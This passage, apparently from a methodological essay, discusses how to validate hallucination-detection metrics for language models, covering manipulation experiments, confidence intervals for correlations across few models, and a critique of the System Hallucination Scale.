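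A gain of this size could therefore come from slightly less noise everywhere or from a large improvement on a few dangerous errors. To tell these apart, the group would have to define confident errors in advance and compute the AUROC for those alone. The current test set contains only about 12 such errors, so the group would need a larger set. In the meantime, it could read the answers on which the two scores disagree most. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar analysis for benchmarks, in which researchers check whether failures are associated with a property the benchmark was not meant to measure.

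### Manipulation and replication

The most useful experiments are those where rival explanations predict different results. Here, one explanation is that knowledge strain measures missing knowledge, and the other is that it measures improbable wording.

| Change | Prediction if the score measures missing knowledge | Prediction if it measures improbable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Put the needed fact in the prompt | Falls | Falls |
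| Ask about a more obscure person | Rises | Rises |
| Ask for the same answer in archaic English | Stays the same | Rises |

The test should include the first two changes, because a score that failed to respond to them would be hard to defend. But only the third can distinguish between the explanations. The group should limit that comparison to answers whose facts stay the same, since an unusual style may also cause mistakes. If the sequence score rose while knowledge strain stayed flat, that would show a difference between the two that was hidden on ordinary answers, where they are correlated.

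Tests that use only one kind of case can mislead. Lin describes a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which models read stories about social blunders and judged whether a speaker had known something. Llama 2 70B passed the standard version, where the right answer is that the speaker did not know. But it failed to distinguish stories implying that the speaker did know from neutral ones, so it had probably been answering "did not know" regardless of the story. GPT-4 failed the standard version because it avoided committing to an answer, and it succeeded when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't. A metric can similarly pass or fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure.

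For the replication, the group should keep the formula, direction and threshold fixed. It should change the dataset and the model separately at first, to tell which one caused a failure. It should also record the exact model version and the date, because companies update models without changing their names. Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. If knowledge strain worked on trivia but not on summaries, the group could still make a claim about trivia.

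### How many models are enough

Many claims about metrics rest on a comparison of models, and there are seldom many models. Young's two classifiers of reasoning faithfulness, for example, ranked 12 models with a correlation of 0.67. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r over n models, researchers usually convert it to another scale:

z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 95% interval on that scale is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting its ends back gives the interval for the correlation. For a correlation of 0.67 across 12 models, z is 0.81 and the margin is 0.65, so the correlation could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. The classifiers might therefore rank models almost identically or barely agree. The method is approximate and makes intervals for rank correlations slightly too narrow.

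| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.82 to 0.99 |
| 6 | −0.31 to 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| 150 | 0.57 to 0.75 |

The table assumes that the models are independent. Models from one family share training data and methods, so a second model from the same family adds less information than one from a different family. If 12 models came from four families and the members of each family behaved identically, they would count as four models. In practice, 12 models from four families fall somewhere between the table's rows for 4 and 12.

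Testing each model on several datasets does not solve this. Şenol and colleagues had 28 observations, but these came from seven models on four datasets. They call coherence "empirically orthogonal" to the measures based on final answers because its correlation with correctness was −0.083 and not statistically significant. Even if the 28 observations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.44 to 0.30. That interval includes zero, but it is too wide to be evidence of discriminant validity, which requires a narrow interval close to zero.

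Lin compares collecting many responses from one model to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. Researchers can average the responses from each model before comparing models, or use a statistical model that accounts for the grouping. They can also check the result by resampling whole models instead of single responses. Lin considers all these methods unreliable with fewer than about five independent models, and in that case recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested.

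### An example of listing missing evidence

The System Hallucination Scale, the questionnaire on how reliable a model seems to its users, is a good example because the two published versions of its paper report nearly the same statistics but make different claims.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 | 193, with 386 evaluations between them |
| Prompts | Researchers set them in advance | Participants wrote their own |
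| Description of the study | A "real-world evaluation" | A supervised session meant to elicit hallucinations |
| Construct | Hallucination risk | Perceived reliability |
| Relation to older questionnaires | Claims to predict more than they do | Plans to compare them |

The earlier version's claim to predict more than established questionnaires is a claim of incremental validity. Its statistical analysis covered agreement among the items and raters, correlations among the five parts of the questionnaire, and the distribution of responses, none of which tests prediction. The comparison with older questionnaires concerned their design, such as the number of items and the scoring method.

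The later version of *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists six things it does not claim, including that the questionnaire detects hallucinations and that the study ranks models. It also plans a comparison with an objective measure, which it has not yet made, and states in advance that a correlation below 0.20 would count against the scale. Few papers that propose hallucination metrics specify a result that would count against the metric.

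The sample must be large enough to test the correlation against the threshold. With 100 conversations, an observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38. The correlation can also be low because people judge reliability badly, even if the questionnaire measures their perceptions accurately. A low correlation would rule out using the questionnaire to estimate hallucination, but the questionnaire could still be a valid measure of perceived reliability.

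In 42 evaluations, several people rated the same conversation, and their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the ratings depend on the conversation as well as on the rater's general trust in computers. The evidence that the five parts are distinct is weaker. Ratings of factual accuracy and source reliability correlated at 0.72, which the earlier version describes as related but not redundant. Each part has only two items, and the correlations between those items imply reliabilities of about 0.88 and 0.83 for these two parts. Correcting for this imperfect reliability raises the correlation between the two parts from 0.72 to 0.84.

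The two versions report different numbers of participants but the same internal consistency (0.87, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.90) and the same average scores for factual accuracy, source reliability and deceptive presentation. An interval that wide fits about 200 independent responses, while 386 would give roughly 0.85 to 0.89. Anyone who cites these figures should check which responses they cover.

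A list of missing evidence is useful even for a metric that passes most of its tests. Bean and colleagues suggest that authors publish their checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. For knowledge strain, the list would include its performance on confident errors, on answers in an unusual style and on a second model.

### Whether a working detector needs a construct

A detector that finds errors is useful whatever it measures, as long as someone has validated it where it will be used. If a company has checked that a score finds most of the bad answers in its own customer service, it doesn't matter to the company whether the score measures doubt or answer length. Lin similarly asks for less evidence when a language model serves as a tool than when researchers make claims about its psychology. Someone who uses a model to sort text, for example, mainly has to show that it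 agrees with human coders or some other standard.

The defence covers only that use. Suppose the company flags answers of more than 60 words because most of its errors occur there, and the rule flags 20% of answers. The company then adopts a model that makes fewer errors but writes longer answers, and the rule flags 40%. As an alarm, the rule now wastes reviewers' time, and a new check would show this. But if the company had been publishing the share of flagged answers as its hallucination rate, it would report that hallucinations had doubled even though they had become rarer.

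Disengagement reports for driverless cars have caused the same confusion. Companies testing these cars in California had to report how often the automation disengaged. The reports contain useful information about each company's tests, but the state's motor vehicle department says they are not a comparison between companies, which choose their own vehicles and routes. Lin and colleagues conclude that a signal can be useful for monitoring a system but unsuitable for ranking it against another. The makers of a hallucination detector need evidence of its construct validity when they say what it measures, use it to compare models, or recommend it for data it has not been tested on.

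### Whether psychometric methods suit language models

A second objection is that psychologists developed these methods for large groups of independent people with fairly stable traits, whereas language models are few, related to one another and subject to sudden updates. Methods such as factor analysis can give strange results on them. Lin cites cases in which models answered personality questionnaires and the items grouped by whether agreement counted for or against a trait, rather than by which trait they were meant to measure.

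The objection is strong against claims about differences between models. For example, showing that the tendency to guess is a trait separate from knowledge would take many independent models, which may not exist. Until they do, researchers can describe the models they tested.

However, most of the steps above don't need a population of models. A claim that a score detects one model's errors is about that model's answers, and researchers can collect thousands of those. With a single model, they can compute the table of correlations across answers, audit the labels and test incremental validity. Lin likewise considers it safer to generalise to a defined population of questions than from a handful of models to all models.

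The questions need to be independent too. If there are m questions about each passage, and answers about one passage have a correlation of c, the effective number of answers is:

effective number = total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × c]

With 1,000 answers, ten per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000/2.8, or about 357. Margins of error based on all 1,000 would be too small by a factor of about 1.7.

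Language models also allow experiments that psychologists can't run on people. Researchers can return a model to exactly the same state, change one word and ask again, or edit its parameters and compare the copies. Manipulation therefore provides more of the evidence than it usually does for a test of anxiety. Methods borrowed from psychology may also work better once they are adapted to models. Lin describes a 2025 adaptation by Ma and colleagues of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how closely people associate pairs of ideas. Its scores for how positive a model's associations with neutral words were correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the model later wrote. When a questionnaire fails on a model, the problem may be the method or the construct, and testing with a second method can help to show which.
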